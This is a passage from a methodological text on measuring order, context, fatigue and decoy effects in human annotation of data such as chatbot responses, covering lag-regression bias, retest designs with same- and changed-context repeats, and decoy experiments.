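Many studies of sequence effects have no independent measure of quality. They use a *lag regression*, which replaces the quality of the previous item with the label that the annotator has just given it:

Y_jt = a_i + s_j + ρY_j,t−1 + e_jt

ρ is positive if the last label pulls the next one towards it and negative if it pushes the next one away, but ordinary differences in severity can also produce either sign.

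Suppose that ρ is really zero and the analyst leaves out s_j. A generous annotator's previous label tends to be high, and so does the current one, because both contain the same s_j. The estimate of ρ is then

σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_w²),

where σ_s² is the variance of severity between annotators and σ_w² is the variance of labels within an annotator. With standard deviations of 0.5 and 1 point, this gives 0.20, which looks like substantial assimilation.

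The obvious remedy is to subtract each annotator's mean from that annotator's labels, which removes s_j. In short batches this creates a bias in the other direction. In a batch of T items the first has no predecessor, so the regression uses T − 1 labels. Leaving aside differences between items, subtracting the means gives

Y_jt − Ȳ_j = ρ(Y_j,t−1 − Ȳ_j,−1) + (e_jt − ē_j),

where Ȳ_j,−1 is the mean of the annotator's previous labels and ē_j is the mean of the noise. The noise in the previous label is part of Y_j,t−1. It is also part of ē_j, with a weight of 1/(T − 1), and ē_j has a minus sign. So whenever the previous label is high by luck, the last bracket is a little lower, and the regression attributes this to the previous label. Hausman and Pinkovskiy (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic Panel Models*, work through the general case and find that this contribution is always negative. With many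 annotators, the bias is −1/(T − 1) if ρ is zero and approximately −(1 + ρ)/(T − 1) otherwise.

Economists call this *Nickell bias*. The table gives the estimate that an analyst should expect for three true values of ρ.

| True ρ | Batches of 10 | Batches of 20 | Batches of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (assimilation) | −0.02 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 0 (no carryover) | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| −0.1 (contrast) | −0.20 | −0.15 | −0.11 |

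In batches of ten, annotators who ignore the previous item appear to show contrast, and a real assimilation effect of 0.1 almost disappears. Hiring more annotators makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Controlling for the quality of the current item reduces the bias somewhat. *A further look at Modified ML estimation of the panel AR(1) model* (2025) gives an exact formula in which the bias is proportional to the share of noise in the variance of the previous label. If item quality explains half of that variance, the bias in batches of ten falls from −0.11 to about −0.06. Other coefficients are also biased, though less. In the setting that Demetrescu, Frondel and colleagues (2025) study in *Fixed Effects, Lagged Dependent Variables, and Bracketing*, the bias in these other coefficients shrinks with the square of the series length.

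One correction is the split-panel jackknife, which Mei, Sheng and Shi (2023) recommend in *Nickell Bias in Panel Local Projection*. The analyst estimates ρ from the whole series and from each half, then doubles the whole-series estimate and subtracts the average of the two half-series estimates. Halving a series roughly doubles the bias, so the subtraction roughly cancels it. The correction is reasonable for batches of 100 but less reliable for batches of ten, where each half has only five labels.

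*Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) takes another approach in its study of asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. Chen and colleagues explain in slides on this work that they avoid subtracting individual means because doing so introduces a negative bias. They instead control for the average of the person's other decisions. If the person's severity is constant, those decisions are all equally informative about it, so the most recent one should add no further information about the current decision unless it influences that decision.

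Slow changes in severity are harder to deal with because they can look like carryover. If an annotator is generous for half an hour and then strict, neighbouring labels will resemble each other more than distant ones. Gupta and Brody (2022), in *Limitations of a proposed correction for slow drifts in decision criterion*, simulated a decision-maker whose threshold drifted slowly and who ignored the past. The choices still appeared to depend on the previous choice and on whether it had been correct.

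Other researchers had proposed a correction for this. They reasoned that a choice cannot influence an earlier one, so any apparent backward influence must come from drift and can be subtracted from the forward influence. Gupta and Brody found that this works if there is only drift, but distorts the result if there is also real carryover. If each label partly copies the one before, neighbouring labels are correlated equally in both directions, so the subtraction removes the real effect. They recommend fitting a model that includes both drift and carryover, although its results depend on the assumptions about how drift behaves.

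### Using the quality of the previous item

Because the order is randomised, the reference quality of the previous item cannot depend on the annotator's severity, mood or tiredness. The first regression in this section therefore uses Q_j,t−1 instead of the previous label, which can depend on all three. The annotator's mean can stay in the model because the panel's scores contain none of that annotator's noise.

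The regression needs to include the effect of the current item, a_i. Mei and colleagues show that Nickell bias can appear even in a regression without a lagged outcome, if the error term contains something that later serves as a predictor. Omitting a_i could cause this bias, because the current item's quality would be left in the error term and then serve as a predictor one slot later, as the quality of the previous item.

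Including a_i also removes the false contrast that arises because an item cannot follow itself. Li and Ding had the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash accept or reject the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. It accepted 73.0% of proposals that followed a rejection and 66.6% of those that followed an acceptance. Even if every verdict depended only on the proposal, there would be a gap of about 3.4 percentage points because no proposal can follow itself. That is more than half of the 6.4-point gap they observed. When they fitted a model with an effect for each proposal, they still found that an acceptance made another acceptance less likely.

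The experimenter can check the procedure by replacing the previous item's reference quality with the *next* item's. An annotator who has not yet seen the next item cannot react to it, so the coefficient should be close to zero. If it isn't, there is a problem with the randomisation or the controls. This check avoids the problem with the correction that Gupta and Brody criticise, because carryover from the current item can affect the next item's label but not its reference quality.

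Like β in the neighbour-quality regression, γ combines reactions to the previous item with reactions to its label. Chen and colleagues tried to separate these using a field experiment in India that had randomised the order of loan files. Loan officers were more likely to reject an application after approving the previous one. Among officers with moderate approval rates and flat pay, this tendency reversed up to 9% of decisions. Once the analysis included the previous decision, the previous file's measured quality no longer mattered. This suggests that officers expected a rejection to be "due" (the *gambler's fallacy*) and were not comparing one file with the next. Chen and colleagues concede that they may have measured quality with error, which would also weaken its apparent influence.

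### Yes-or-no answers and translation scores

Mathur and colleagues ran lag regressions on crowdsourced datasets. In two of the tasks, workers chose between two answers. In one, they judged whether one sentence followed from another, in batches of 20. In the other, they judged which of two events happened first, in batches of ten. The analysis controlled for an expert's answer and for the worker's share of "true" answers on other items.

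After Mathur and colleagues excluded workers who gave the same answer throughout a batch, the coefficients were −0.192 and −0.511, meaning that a "true" answer lowered the odds of another "true" by about 17% in the first task and 40% in the second. The exclusion matters because a worker who always gives the same answer repeats the previous one regardless of the item. With all workers included, the second task's coefficient was +0.198 (not statistically significant).

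The effect had the opposite sign in translation scoring, where workers rated 100 translations per batch on a 100-point scale and tended to give slightly higher scores after a higher score. The coefficient on the previous score was 0.030 for reliable workers and 0.192 for those who failed the quality checks. Among the reliable workers, it fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last third, perhaps because they had settled on a scale. Ratings of emotion in news headlines showed no significant dependence among the better workers. Six other ratings came between any two ratings of the same emotion, which may have weakened the influence.

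The gap described earlier, between translations that followed a high-scoring one and those that followed a low-scoring one, was 0.18 with one worker per translation, 0.14 with five, and still 0.12 with 15, all of whom read the translations in the same order. These gaps seem too large for a coefficient of 0.030. The top and bottom thirds of a normal distribution are on average about 2.2 standard deviations apart, so the coefficient predicts a gap of only 0.07.

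Part of the discrepancy probably comes from the control variable. Mathur and colleagues had no expert scores, so they controlled for the mean score that workers gave the current translation. All those workers had seen the same previous translation, so the mean already includes the carryover they share, and controlling for it hides some of the effect. The raw gap has a different weakness because it compares different translations, and those that followed good translations may have been better themselves. Each third contains about 400 translations. If their mean scores have a standard deviation of 0.6, chance differences in quality give the gap a standard error of about 0.04. A gap of 0.12 is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the true carryover could be well above or below 0.12.

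### Hate speech labels across 50 slots

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, looked for drift in a dataset of 3,000 tweets that Kern and colleagues had collected. The tweets were divided into 60 random batches of 50, and 15 annotators labelled each batch, which left 44,550 labels after exclusions. With each later position in the batch, the share of hate speech labels fell by 0.057 percentage points and the share of offensive language labels by 0.090. Over a whole batch, the declines total about 2.8 and 4.5 percentage points.

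The order within each batch was random, but all 15 annotators saw the same order, so each tweet had the same position for everyone. The chance arrangement of 3,000 tweets could therefore produce a trend in the labels even without drift. If somewhat more of the hateful tweets landed in early positions, every annotator would label fewer tweets as hateful later in the batch.

The published standard errors don't seem to allow for this. With independent labels, the standard error of the slope is

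√(p(1 − p) / (n × Var(t))),

where p is the share of positive labels, n their total number and Var(t) the variance of the slot number, which is 208 for slots 1 to 50. For hate speech, p is about 0.30. With n = 44,550 the formula gives 0.00015, which is exactly the standard error that Beck and colleagues report. If all annotators agreed on every tweet, there would be only 3,000 independent observations, and the standard error would be 0.00058. The slope of −0.00057 would then be no larger than its standard error.

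The correct standard error lies between these extremes and depends on the correlation r between two annotators' labels of the same tweet. With about 15 labels per tweet, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 14r). If r is 0.3, the hate speech slope is 1.7 standard errors from zero and the offensive language slope is 2.5. The hate speech slope stops being significant at the 5% level when r exceeds about 0.2, and the offensive language slope when r exceeds about 0.5. An r above 0.2 would not be surprising, because some tweets are plainly hateful and others plainly harmless. The evidence for a decline in offensive language labels is therefore stronger than the evidence for a decline in hate speech labels.

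Beck and colleagues found similar slopes when they controlled for the annotator, the batch or the version of the labelling screen. None of these controls accounts for how the tweets were arranged within batches. Controlling for each tweet would, but that is impossible here because each tweet always appears in the same slot. All five versions of the screen used the same orders, so they don't count as five replications. A better test would keep each tweet's 15 labels together, reshuffle the tweets' slots within each batch many times, and compare the observed slope with the slopes from the reshuffled data.

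Even if a slope remained after this test, its cause would be unclear. Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom, but say they cannot use their data to test hypotheses about contrast, learning or burden. Annotators may also get used to offensive language as they read more of it. If annotators saw the tweets in different orders, the experimenter could compare labels for the same tweet in slot 40 when it followed mild tweets and when it followed vicious ones. If fatigue were the only cause, the label should be the same in both cases.

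### All 120 orders of five circles

With very few items, an experimenter can use every possible order. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, showed 240 online workers five circles of different sizes, one at a time, and asked where each ranked among the five. The workers answered on a ten-point scale and could not go back. Five items have 120 possible orders, and two workers saw each order. Every circle therefore appeared equally often in every position and after every possible set of predecessors, so a chance imbalance in the orders cannot explain the results.

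The two smallest circles got lower scores the later they appeared, and the largest got somewhat higher ones. Workers started near the middle of the scale and spread their scores out as they saw more circles. A simple model by Wang and Pananjady captures this by giving the current circle a score of r/(t + 1), on a scale from 0 to 1, where r is its rank from the bottom among the t circles seen so far. The smallest circle gets 0.50 if it appears first and 0.17 if it appears fifth, while the largest goes from 0.50 to 0.83.

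In this model, the average score over all five circles is 0.50 in every slot. A regression with a single drift term δ would therefore give an estimate of zero for δ, even though the smallest circle's score falls by two thirds. An analyst should add the product of slot and quality to the regression so that the drift can depend on the item's quality.

In a second experiment, 50 workers each rated ten circles, with the five largest in the last five slots. Half of the workers saw the five smallest circles first and then gave the large ones an average of 8.99 out of 10. The other half saw the same five large circles twice and gave them an average of 7.94 the first time and 6.78 the second. Wang and Pananjady treated each group's 125 scores for the last five slots as separate observations, although each worker gave five of them. This matters little here, because the 2.2-point gap between the groups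 in those slots would still be about four standard errors even if a worker's five scores carried no more information than one.

Some workers gave scores in an order they knew was wrong. Fifty workers saw the smallest circle first and the second-smallest last, after three larger ones. Of the 25 who correctly remembered that the last circle was larger than the first, 16 had given scores that didn't match that order. The task makes such effects likely, since the instructions asked for a rank within the set and circles are easy to compare. A company that asks for scores against a fixed guideline should expect smaller effects.

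### Time of day and fatigue at Bing

Scores can vary with the hour and the day of the week as well as with slot number, as Thomas and colleagues found in several hundred thousand labels from Microsoft's search engine Bing. On a 100-point scale, the hourly averages ranged from 3.79 points below the overall mean to 2.71 above it, with the lowest scores between 2 and 6 in the morning. Averages by day of the week ranged from 1.02 points below the mean to 1.22 above it. Two versions of the search engine usually differ by a few points at most, so labelling one version at night and the other at noon could reverse a comparison.

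The hourly differences persisted when the model allowed for differences between judges, so they are not due only to stricter people working at night. But nobody assigned the working hours at random, and a judge working at 4 a.m. may be having an unusual day. In an order experiment, varying the starting times helps separate fatigue from the time of day. If every annotator starts at nine, slot 1 always falls in the morning and slot 200 in the afternoon, so δ will combine the two effects.

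The rise in scores over a session came with other signs of tiredness. Each further label took 0.16 seconds less, and consecutive scores became more alike. Thomas and colleagues interpret this as judges putting less mental effort into each label and settling on a good score without checking. Speed alone would be weak evidence of tiredness. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators went from about 20 seconds per tweet to under nine, but their agreement fell most sharply only after their speed had levelled off.

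The same annotators also gave longer and longer runs of identical labels. Carryover could cause this, but so could a change in how often they used each label. With two labels and no carryover, the average run lengthens from 2.0 to about 2.4 when one label's share rises from 50% to 70%.

Thomas and colleagues also examined the first label of each session. When it was "perfect", the judge used that label 47% more often than usual in the rest of the session. The second label was the most likely to match the first, and the excess of matches disappeared some time after the tenth. Constant generosity cannot explain this decline, because it would keep the match rate high throughout. A generous mood that fades over ten labels could explain it, and would produce the same pattern as anchoring on the first label. To separate the two, an experimenter could choose the first document of each session at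 random and test whether its reference quality predicts the next ten labels.

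## Repeating items to separate context from ordinary inconsistency

Randomising batches and orders shows how far context shifts labels on average, but not how many individual labels would change if the items appeared alongside different ones, because each annotator normally sees an item only once. To estimate that number, the experimenter has to show annotators some items twice.

The familiar way to repeat items is a *test-retest check*, in which an annotator labels some items, labels them again later, and the experimenter counts the changes. Suppose Maria gave response 12 a 4 in March and gives it a 3 in April, when it appears among stronger responses. The stronger responses may have lowered her score, but she may also have wavered, come to think less of the response, or changed her standards with experience. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), researchers had people label the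 same texts before and after a period of annotation work to study how their competence developed.

A plain retest lumps these causes together. Separating them takes a comparison group of items that come back with their context unchanged.

### Two kinds of repeat

A *same-context repeat* shows an annotator the same item again with the same neighbours in the same arrangement, while a *changed-context repeat* shows it again among different neighbours. If the delay is the same for both, ordinary inconsistency, learning and changes of opinion should affect them equally, and any extra label changes among the changed-context repeats come from the context.

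With batches of five, the procedure could look like this:

1. Each annotator labels ten random batches of five responses.
2. The experimenter draws five of the ten batches by lot for the same-context arm. The other five, A to E, form the changed-context arm.
3. Two weeks later, the annotator gets the same-context batches again exactly as they were.
4. The responses from A to E return in five new batches, arranged as in the table below.
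5. Every response has a new identifier, and the ten batches arrive in random order.

| New batch | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | B2 | C3 | D4 | E5 |
| 2 | B1 | C2 | D3 | E4 | A5 |
| 3 | C1 | D2 | E3 | A4 | B5 |
| 4 | D1 | E2 | A3 | B4 | C5 |
| 5 | E1 | A2 | B3 | C4 | D5 |

A3 is the third response in old batch A. Every response keeps its slot, and no two responses from the same old batch share a new one. For batches of 20, the same pattern with ten old batches leaves each response with only one of its 19 old neighbours. A third arm, with the old neighbours in a new order, would show how much of the effect comes from order alone.

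The delay has to be equal because labels change more as time passes. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies that varied the delay. In one, annotators matched words between translated sentences, and their consistency fell steadily across retests at one week, two weeks and a month. In the other, inconsistency in ratings grew as the interval rose from a few minutes to a few days. If the company replayed the unchanged batches the next day but showed the new ones two weeks later, the extra inconsistency from the longer delay would look like a context effect.

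### Estimating the variance due to context

Let Y₁ and Y₂ be the two labels that one annotator gives one item, and let D = Y₂ − Y₁. The item's quality, the annotator's severity and the annotator's stable taste are the same both times, so they cancel. What remains is the shift k from the context, the momentary noise e, and any lasting change of opinion, o:

- same-context repeat: D = (e₂ − e₁) + o
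- changed-context repeat: D = (k₂ − k₁) + (e₂ − e₁) + o

The difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw, so the estimator halves the squared differences. Let τ² be the variance of the context shift, σ² the variance of the momentary noise, and ω² the mean of o². If the three parts are independent of one another, the expected values are

- same-context repeats: ½E(D²) = σ² + ω²/2
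- changed-context repeats: ½E(D²) = τ² + σ² + ω²/2

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves τ². To estimate it, the experimenter squares every difference, halves the mean of the squares in each arm, and subtracts the same-context result from the changed-context result.

Here is an example with invented scores from 1 to 5 and 200 repeats in each arm.

| | Same-context repeats | Changed-context repeats |
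|---|---|---|
| Score unchanged | 140 | 116 |
| Score differs by 1 point | 56 | 74 |
| Score differs by 2 points | 4 | 10 |
| Flip rate | 30% | 42% |
| Half the mean squared difference | 0.18 | 0.285 |

The estimate of τ² is 0.285 − 0.18 = 0.105, so a typical context shifts a score by about 0.32 points. In a plain retest with new neighbours, 42% of scores would have changed, but 30% would have changed even with the same neighbours.

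If the repeats are treated as independent, the 95% interval for τ is roughly 0.16 to 0.43 points. The real uncertainty is larger because labels from the same batch are not independent. A randomisation test that reassigns whole batches to the two arms accounts for this dependence. If annotators drop out and leave the arms uneven, a mixed model (which estimates several sources of variance together) can replace the simple subtraction.

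The estimate leaves out any effect that all batches share. It also has no sign, so it can't distinguish contrast from assimilation. To tell them apart, the experimenter can use the changed-context arm to regress D on the change in the neighbours' reference quality.

The same-context figure includes both wavering and lasting changes of opinion. A third label helps separate them. Maria's scores will tend to go back and forth if she is wavering (4, 3, 4) and to stay at the new value if she has changed her mind (4, 3, 3).

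### Flip rates for yes-or-no labels

If a label is either 1 or 0, D² is 1 when the label flips and 0 when it doesn't, so the mean squared difference is the flip rate. Suppose an annotator flags a comment with probability p each time. The labels differ if the annotator flags it only the first time or only the second time, which gives

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

The flip rate is 50% for a comment with p = 0.5, but only 18% for one with p = 0.9.

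Now suppose p depends on the context. An annotator flags a comment with probability 0.9 in mild batches and 0.5 in vicious ones, and both kinds of batch are equally common. In a same-context repeat, p is the same both times, so the flip rate is the average of 18% and 50%, or 34%. In a changed-context repeat, the experimenter draws the new batch independently of the old one. Each label then has an average probability of 0.7 of being a flag, and the flip rate is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. The gap of 8 percentage points is twice the variance of p between contexts (0.04).

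Context is less likely to change the labels of easy items, so a small gap on those items doesn't show that context would have little effect on hard ones.

### Annotators who remember their answers

An annotator who remembers giving response 12 a 4 may give it a 4 again. If annotators copy 20% of their old labels in both arms, the estimate of τ² is 20% too low. Memory distorts the estimate more when it is stronger in the same-context arm. Suppose context has no effect and the noise variance is 0.18, but annotators copy 30% of their labels in replayed batches and 10% in new ones. The measured variances are then 0.126 and 0.162, and the difference of 0.036 looks like a context effect of τ = 0.19 points.

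Annotators are more likely to remember responses when a whole batch is repeated, because recognising one response helps them recall the rest. If an annotator has an independent 5% chance of recognising each response, the chance of recognising at least one is 23% in a batch of five and 64% in a batch of 20. Annotators are just as likely to recognise at least one response in a rearranged batch, but this doesn't help them recall the others, which came from different batches. Smaller batches and longer delays reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

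To test whether annotators remember the repeats, the experimenter can show them a mixture of repeated responses and similar new ones after the last label, and ask which they saw in the first round. Asking earlier would alert them to the repeats. If annotators say they saw 45% of the same-context repeats, 30% of the changed-context repeats and 25% of the new responses, they remember the same-context repeats better. Deleting the responses that annotators recognised could unbalance the arms, because memorable responses may also be unusually good or bad ones that get stable labels anyway.

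Another test is to randomly assign batches in both arms to come back after either two weeks or six. If memory causes the gap between the arms, the gap should shrink as memories fade, whereas an ordinary context effect should stay about the same.

### Does choice blindness mean that annotators forget?

An experiment by Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, might suggest that memory is hardly a problem. Fifty online workers each chose the better chatbot response in 20 pairs. After some choices, workers saw a single response on a new page, were told they had selected it, and were asked why. In four trials per person, this was the response they had rejected. Workers failed to point out the swap in 182 of 200 cases (91%), an effect psychologists call *choice blindness*.

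The result shows that people can let a swapped choice pass within seconds of making it, but not that they have forgotten what they read. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the worker explicitly said that they had not selected the response shown. In 69 of the 200 cases, the worker did not say this but wrote a reason that fitted their original choice, not the response on the page. One worker praised details about Columbus that appeared only in the response they had chosen. This kind of memory could also influence a repeated label, even if the annotator would say they didn't recognise the item.

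The layout also made the swap hard to spot, because the page showed one response without the other response or an A or B label. Wu points out that professional annotation platforms often keep both responses in view. Wu did not test whether the workers would recognise a pair shown again later.

The 91% is also not a flip rate, because the workers chose before the swap and never judged the pairs again. A worker who missed all four swaps might still make the same 20 choices the next day. To learn how much annotators remember about their labels, the company would have to run the recognition test on its own repeats.

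### Delays, sides and the choice of items

There is no standard delay before repeating an item. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie et al.) reviews 56 papers that measured annotators' agreement with themselves. Of these, 15 didn't give enough information to work out the interval, and most of the others repeated items within the same session, when memory is freshest. The longest interval was a year. The paper's own experiment used two weeks, which seems a reasonable starting point for chatbot responses too.

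A much longer delay gives annotators time to reinterpret the task. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact" or "disruption". The expert did this three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries stayed fairly stable, but many labels changed. The changes followed a pattern in two of the myths, where the expert often started the same function one step earlier or later in the text. The expert had invented the seven functions, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the changes.

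Repeats lengthen the job, which can make labels less consistent. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites a warning by the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff that retesting can introduce carelessness, distraction and lower standards when people are tired. If the replayed and rearranged batches are spread evenly over the second round, fatigue affects both arms equally and cancels out when the arms are compared.

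In pairwise choices, the experimenter must also decide whether to swap the two responses' sides when a pair is repeated. Without a swap, an annotator who remembers only clicking on the left will look consistent. With a swap, that annotator will pick the other response, as will someone who habitually prefers the left. The first round can distinguish these two people, because a habit pushes the share of left-hand choices above 50%. A sensible compromise is to swap sides in a random half of the pairs in each arm, so that the experimenter can measure the effect of side without biasing the comparison between arms.

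Repeating a random sample of items gives a result that applies to the whole dataset. Borderline items flip more often, which makes a context effect easier to detect, but including too many of them exaggerates the overall flip rate. Suppose 20% of a company's items are borderline and flip 40% of the time, while the rest flip 10% of the time. The overall flip rate is 16%, but if borderline items make up half of the repeats, the raw rate is 25%. The experimenter should therefore weight the two groups by their real shares of the dataset.

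Some datasets contain repeats by accident. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single annotator analysed the grammar of medieval Latin documents, which are full of set phrases. The same phrase often recurred weeks or months later in a different document, without the earlier decision in view. Such repeats require no extra work, but people tend to be most consistent on set phrases, so the study treats its consistency figures as an upper limit for the rest of the corpus.

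### What retests have found

Few annotation projects measure test-retest reliability. The 56 papers that Abercrombie and colleagues found are less than 0.07% of an archive of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers. Many of those papers involve no annotation, so the share among annotation projects must be higher, but more than half of the 56 came from machine translation. Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams, and very few had measured test-retest reliability. One said of the idea, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

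The table gives five retests. κ is Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance).

| Study | Annotators and task | Delay | Agreement with own earlier labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 10 people, 75 comparisons of chatbot responses | Three days | 68.0% preferred the same response |
| *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* | 2 researchers, 80 phrases each, annoying or not | Later in the same round | 61 and 67 of 80 labels unchanged |
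| *Consistency is Key* | 16 crowd workers, 50 items in each of four tasks | Two weeks | 74.2% (69.2% to 80.5% by task) |
| *Correction as Annotation* | 1 expert, 286 decisions on Latin words | Weeks or months | 99.3% to 100% |
| Shvets | 1 expert, three myths | Five weeks to ten months | κ of 0.17 to 0.29 for labels, 0.47 to 0.73 for boundaries |

None of these studies had two arms, so we can't tell from them how much of the inconsistency came from context. The study of Sumerian myths comes closest to having same-context repeats, since the expert always read the complete text in its fixed order, and the labels still changed a great deal. A company that saw agreement this low after reshuffling its batches might blame the new neighbouring items for changes that would have happened anyway. However, one expert's reading of Sumerian myths is very different from scoring chatbot answers.

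The 68.0% agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* may sound worse than it is. If a participant favored one response with the same probability p in every comparison, and never rated the two about the same on the repeat, a flip rate of 32% would mean that p = 0.8. The same rate would also result if participants were certain about 36% of the comparisons and tossed a coin for the rest. Two labels per comparison are not enough to distinguish these cases. With only 75 comparisons, the true agreement could also lie between about 57% and 79%.

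Participants who first called a response "much better" stuck to it in 34 of 46 cases, compared with 17 of 29 for "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested their reward model only on the clear preferences. The direction of the difference is plausible, but the difference is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so the retest alone is weak justification for discarding all the slight preferences.

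In the study of annoying phrases, the researchers used changed-context repeats, showing each annotator 40 early items from each of two rounds again, hidden among other items. Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". One annotator moved three items into the "annoying" category and four out of it, and the other moved two in and none out. Counting changes in each direction separates drift, which moves labels mainly one way, from wavering, which moves about as many each way. A flip rate combines the two. The unchanged shares of 76% and 84% are also partly due to one label being so common. An annotator who called a random 80% of items legitimate each time would give at least 64% of all items the same label twice.

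The 74.2% consistency rate in *Consistency is Key* probably understates how consistent crowd workers are in general. Abercrombie and colleagues chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed strongly, and 14 of the 30 people who began the first task didn't complete both rounds of all four tasks.

### Identical exchanges with different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in two existing datasets, including PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses. In PRISM, they found 683 pairs of identical or very similar exchanges scored by the same person. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs, and in 44 of those 136, the prompt, response and model were exactly the same. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the message "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer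 about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

These cases show that people sometimes contradict themselves badly, but not how often. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases from pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points, so the average gap of 35 points describes only the contradictions. A rate for identical exchanges would also have to count those that got similar scores. The 20% figure (136 of 683) is a rate, but it includes exchanges that were similar but not identical and might deserve different scores.

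Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases by likely cause, attributing 25 to people having no real preference, as with the greeting, and 14 to preferences people had formed on the spot. The study did not hold the surrounding responses constant, so context effects could have caused some of the cases in either group. For example, a bland greeting might get 100 after several unhelpful replies and 10 after several warm ones.

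The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains no true repeats. Its annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100, and Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar prompts. In 240 of 673 comparisons, the same person's ratings were at least 15 points apart. But 392 of the 673 involved pairs in which one prompt was supposed to be more harmful, so a difference there may not be an inconsistency. The three pairs that differed only in wording are more informative. In 16.7% of those comparisons, the ratings were more than 30 points apart, and one person rated two descriptions of the same way to sabotage a nuclear reactor 100 and 0. These comparisons measure sensitivity to wording, possibly mixed with ordinary inconsistency and context effects.

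Using such checks to remove unreliable annotators can change the results. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.2 points lower on average, and filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissive judgments. But part of this link could come from how much of the rating scale each annotator uses. Someone who uses the whole scale can contradict themselves by 15 points far more easily than someone who rates nearly every prompt between 90 and 100. Removing the inconsistent annotators would then remove the lenient ones, whether or not their judgments were any worse.

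A company that screens annotators by how consistently they rate repeated items should therefore compare people whose average ratings are similar, and judge them on items repeated in the same context. If Maria's scores are stable when batches are replayed and change only when the items have new neighbours, replacing her may not help much, because the next annotator could react to the batches in the same way.

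## Planting decoys in comparison sets

Suppose the company now asks annotators to pick the best of several responses to one prompt, shown side by side, instead of scoring them. To find out whether a third response affects the choice between two others, an experimenter can add a *decoy*, a response she expects few people to pick.

In this example, a user asks how vaccines work. Response A is accurate but dense, and response B is easy to read but gets several facts wrong. The table gives invented quality scores from 0 to 10 for both responses and for four others that the experimenter could add.

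| Response | Accuracy | Clarity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 9 |
| Decoy for A | 7 | 4 |
| Decoy for B | 4 | 7 |
| Copy of B | 5 | 9 |
| Extreme response | 10 | 2 |

The decoy for A is less accurate and less clear than A, so A *dominates* it. B doesn't dominate this decoy, because the decoy is more accurate than B. The decoy for B is less accurate and less clear than B but clearer than A, so only B dominates it.

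### Independence, regularity and three effects

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* means that the odds of choosing A over B are the same whatever else is in the comparison set S:

P(A | S) / P(B | S) = P(A | {A, B}) / P(B | {A, B}).

This holds if people follow *Luce's choice rule*, under which each option has a fixed strength v and wins with probability equal to its share of the total strength in the set. The rule is the basis of the multinomial logit (or Bradley–Terry–Luce) model. Seshadri and Ugander (2020) explain in *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* that this is the only probabilistic choice model that satisfies independence, and that many people use it simply because it is easy to fit.

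*Regularity* is a weaker condition, which requires that adding an option never raise the share of an existing one. Suppose A and B each get 50% of the choices, and after the experimenter adds a decoy, A gets 46%, B 40% and the decoy 14%. The odds of A over B have risen from 1 to 1.15, which violates independence but not regularity. Castillo points out that researchers have used "attraction effect" for two different findings, only one of which violates regularity.

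In an *attraction effect*, the decoy for A makes people choose A over B more often. In a *similarity effect*, an added option takes its share mainly from the option it resembles, so a copy of B takes more choices from B than from A. In a *compromise effect*, an extreme option makes a middle one more popular. The extreme response in the table makes A look like a sensible middle course.

The attraction and similarity effects change A's vote share in opposite directions. The decoy for A resembles A, so it may make A look better (attraction) and also take some of A's votes (similarity).

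### The experiment step by step

1. The experimenter collects prompts with two responses that trade accuracy against clarity, and checks in a pilot that annotators split fairly evenly between them.
2. She writes a decoy for each response.
3. Separate annotators compare every decoy with A and with B on accuracy and on clarity. A decoy for A stays in the study only if nearly all of them find it worse than A on both, and most find it more accurate than B.
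4. For each prompt, she randomly assigns annotators to {A, B}, {A, B, decoy for A} or {A, B, decoy for B}. Nobody sees the same prompt twice.
5. She rotates the positions, so that the two orders of the pair and the six orders of each larger set appear equally often.
6. Annotators pick the best response, and she compares the odds of A over B between the arms.

The pilot matters because a decoy can change few choices if almost everyone already prefers A. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) quote an earlier article by Huber and colleagues on this point, and note that decoy research has studied only people who are nearly indifferent between the options. A company that tests only evenly split prompts will therefore tend to overestimate how often decoys affect choices in its ordinary data.

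If the decoy for A contradicts B on a fact, it may alert annotators to one of B's mistakes, and they would then choose A more often for a good reason. It is safer to put the decoy's errors in details that neither A nor B mentions, and to avoid correcting B.

### Comparing the two decoy arms

Here are invented results with 200 choices in each arm.

| Comparison set | A | B | Decoy | Odds of A over B | Log-odds |
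|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 100 | 100 | – | 1.00 | 0 |
| {A, B, decoy for A} | 96 | 88 | 16 | 1.09 | 0.09 |
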